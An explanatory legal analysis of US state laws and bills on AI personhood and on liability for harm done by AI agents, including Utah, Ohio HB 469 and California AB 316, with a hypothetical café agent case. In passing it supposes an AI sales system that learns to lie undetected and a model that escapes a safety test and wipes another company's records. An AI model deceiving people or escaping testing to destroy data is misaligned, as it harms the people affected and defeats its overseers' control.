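Utah's 2024 statute bars courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it. It defines personhood as the rights and obligations of a human being or any other legal person, so AI cannot be given the legal status of a company or a human. The ban does little to constrain the legislature, because a later legislature can repeal the statute. An animal rights group challenged the law in January 2025, but a judge dismissed the case four months later without deciding whether the ban was constitutional.

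North Dakota and Tennessee instead excluded AI from their definitions of "person". North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361*, passed in 2023, did so for the state's statutes. Tennessee made a similar change in April 2026, also excluding algorithms, software and "any type of machine", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Liebman does not count North Dakota's law as a ban, because it only governs how judges read other statutes. A North Dakota judge might therefore have more room than a Utah judge to recognise an AI as a person under judge-made law.

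The Tennessee bill's sponsors cited robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots running for office among their reasons for acting, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But one sponsor, Michele Reneau, wrote in *Machines are tools people are persons*, a post on the campaign site Elect Michele, that the bill did not change corporate law. The bill would therefore stop a company from appointing a robot to a job only where another statute already required a "person" in that job.

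### Ohio's broader bill

Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced a much more ambitious bill, *H. B. No. 469*, in the Ohio General Assembly in September 2025. According to News From The States, he wants courts to blame the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill would bar AI systems from owning property, marrying, or serving as a company's officers, directors or managers. Anything an AI system earned would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so that person could not keep money from creditors by claiming it was the AI's.

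The bill would also make the owner or user who "directed or employed" an AI system responsible for any harm it caused. This looks like strict liability, and *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the legislature's research staff, summarises it as holding users liable. But another clause treats poor supervision as possible negligence, which would be unnecessary if owners were liable regardless of fault. Developers would be liable for defects and for their own negligence. A victim might also argue that a developer was an "owner", because the bill's definition includes anyone who creates an AI system, but would still have to show that the developer had directed or employed the agent.

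One clause could protect parent companies. To pierce the corporate veil and hold a parent liable for a breach of the bill's rules, a victim would have to prove, for example, that the parent had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages. The next clause bars companies from using existing exemptions to evade responsibility for direct harm, so the combined effect is unclear.

The bill was still in committee in the spring of 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives, and will lapse if it does not pass by the end of the year. *HB 1746*, from the Missouri House of Representatives, summarises a very similar bill in Missouri.

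In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic lawmaker in Kentucky, proposed a law under which AI could not be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The law is aimed at people who use AI to carry out crimes, according to Buczek (2026) in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. Such people are generally guilty already if they meant the crime to happen. A ban on personhood would not help prosecutors with the Law Commission's harder example, in which a sales system learns to lie without anyone at the company knowing.

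| | Status | Bars AI from owning property? | Bars AI from managing companies? | Assigns liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Not expressly | No | No |
| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | Not expressly | No | No |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | In effect, by barring the rights of a legal person | Not expressly | No |
| Tennessee | Law, 2026 | Not expressly | Not expressly | No |
| Ohio | Bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly to owners and users |

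### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers developers, deployers and the companies in between. The law does not mention personhood.

Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the injury, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. These exceptions seem to address an objection from two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill without the exceptions, quotes their fear that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved.

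The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded by blaming an AI's autonomy. The only attempt it cited, by Air Canada, failed. Supporters wanted to act before the argument reached more courts. One supporter, the Organization for Social Media Safety, said the state could not wait decades while companies tried out new legal theories. In a letter on the website of the University of San Diego (2025), a sponsor made the same point and noted that some developers had already claimed something like free speech rights for AI.

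The California bill is simple, but it is less powerful than its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, suggested when she called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which also supported the bill, told the committee that it did not make cases any easier for plaintiffs to prove. In an example from a California Legislature analysis, a pedestrian hurt when a navigation AI accelerates still has to show that the company designed or tested the system badly. The analysis adds that AI companies have mostly relied on other defences, such as free speech and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

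AB 316 might also leave a gap if AI agents ever became legal persons. It lets defendants present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", and in California a defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. A developer could therefore ask the jury to assign some of the fault to the agent. A judge might reject this as a version of the defence that the AI acted alone, which AB 316 bans, but the law's wording doesn't settle the question. The developer's argument would be much harder to make if the law also banned AI personhood.

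No published ruling appears to have applied the statute yet. One could come from San Francisco, where a court coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thinking, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Some of the lawsuits date from 2025, so the judge may first have to decide whether AB 316 applies to them.

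### Bills that make developers liable

*Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Tsalidis, Future of Life Institute, 2026) contains a model bill that would ban AI personhood, ban the defence that the AI acted autonomously, and make developers directly liable. The paper presents the bill as an extension of the rules that already apply to cars and medicines. The bill covers only general-purpose models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train and could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled, so it would not cover an agent built on a smaller model.

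The model bill would require courts to treat these models as products, which would help victims most in states where courts still disagree about whether software is a product. A victim would still need to prove a defect. Judges would look at whether humans could control the model, how secure it was and how rigorously the developer had tested it before release.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would go further, but for a narrower group of victims. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that chatbot providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill covers developers and businesses that distribute chatbots. Users could sue for their losses and legal costs, and some violations would carry penalties of $5,000 each. But the provider's duty is to prevent injury "to a user", so someone who wasn't using the chatbot might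 not be able to rely on it. The bill cleared its first committee on 19 October 2026 and was before a second in mid-November.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would suit a case in which a model escapes a safety test and wipes an outside company's records, a case the European product rules handle badly. Senators of both parties have also argued that civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports.

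### The café customer's claim under each law

Suppose the café whose agent ordered the wrong descaler is in Boise, Idaho, and the customer with the burned throat has $60,000 in medical bills. The owner checked the agent's orders carefully, and nobody knows why it chose an industrial chemical. To win, the customer must prove that someone's carelessness or a defect in the agent caused her injury. She would have had to prove the same thing in 2021, before Idaho passed its ban.

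If the café were in another state, or one of the bills were law, her position would change as follows:

| Law or bill | What changes for her | What she must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho's ban | Nothing | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the burn |
| California's AB 316 | The developer cannot argue that the agent acted autonomously | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the burn |
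| Ohio's HB 469 | She may not have to prove that the café owner was careless | That the agent's order caused the burn |
| The model bill | The underlying model counts as a product, if it is large enough | A defect in it, and that the defect caused the burn |
| New Jersey's A5607 | Probably nothing, because the café was the user | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the burn |
| SAFE AI Act draft | She may be able to claim from the developer as a third party | At least that the model's action caused the burn |

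Ohio's bill may help her most against the café, but a small café might not be able to pay $60,000. The four enacted bans, AB 316 and Ohio's bill don't require anyone to carry insurance.

### Arguments for banning personhood early

The main argument for banning AI personhood now is that courts could expand a limited form of it, as they did with companies' rights. A ban would stop state judges from taking the first step, and Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the bans, agree that this is their main effect. A state ban would not bind the US Supreme Court if the Court decided that the federal Constitution gave an AI rights. The danger looks remote because no court has recognised an AI as a person, but judges can change their minds, and Liebman wants them to stop leaving questions of nonhuman personhood to legislatures.

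A legislature may also find it easier to refuse AI agents limited liability now than later, because companies that had built businesses around it would lobby to keep it. But the enacted bans leave open the most practical route to limited liability, letting an AI run an ordinary company. Liebman notes that the scholar Linda Halsey wants Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the legal personhood of companies run by AI. The same conflict could equally justify Ohio's approach of keeping AI out of management.

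Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, opposes AI personhood because she thinks victims could sue the AI but not its developer. That would be true only if the AI's liability replaced the developer's. She also argues, more persuasively, that even if a developer gave its AI some money, victims would usually do better to sue the developer, which has more.

Kalantry also criticises the reasons legislators gave. In Idaho and Utah, sponsors argued that only human beings should be persons, yet both states treat companies as persons. This inconsistency suggests that legislators were thinking more about human dignity than about who pays for accidents, though it doesn't make the bans wrong.

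### Arguments against early bans

Alexander and Caviola's main practical objection is that a ban could make it harder to hold anyone accountable when an advanced agent causes harm and no human was at fault. This matters most for agents whose owners are dead or untraceable. A Utah court could not treat such an agent as a person, even if another state had done so and the agent had enough money to pay its victims.

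The problem may be smaller than it sounds, because American courts can seize property without treating it as a person, as they did with the Silk Road bitcoins. A legislature could let victims claim against an ownerless agent's money in the same way. Ohio would need to word such a rule carefully, since its bill would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable.

They also warn that bans are difficult to undo. Repealing a ban is politically difficult, but it requires only an ordinary legislative vote, and a legislature cannot repeal a constitutional right that the Supreme Court has recognised. If lawmakers are unsure, a ban may therefore be the easier mistake to correct.

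Alexander and Caviola's argument about consciousness is stronger. The bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would declare AI systems non-sentient, and Claggett has said they will never be sentient. Scientists disagree about whether AI could become conscious, and a vote cannot settle the question. Ohio also doesn't need the declaration to make owners pay for their agents' mistakes.

Alexander and Caviola would prefer narrower prohibitions, such as bans on AI voting, AI-human marriage, or AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. A ban on bank accounts would make it harder for an agent to build up wealth, but it would also remove the money that most proposals for limited personhood rely on to pay victims.

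### If federal law overrides the states

Kalantry observes that states have kept regulating AI despite the Trump administration's efforts to stop them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order cannot cancel a state law by itself. California finished another round of AI legislation in September 2026, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes.

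Federal law is unlikely to override the state bans on AI personhood, because they impose no duties on AI companies. It is more likely to override AB 316, and more likely still to override developer liability bills. Victims would lose little without AB 316, since the defence it forbids, that the AI acted alone, has never worked. They would lose far more if Congress also overrode ordinary state negligence and product liability law, which most people injured by AI in the United States have to rely on. According to Transformer, none of the three major AI bills before Congress in early December 2026, including the SAFE AI Act, would override stronger state laws.
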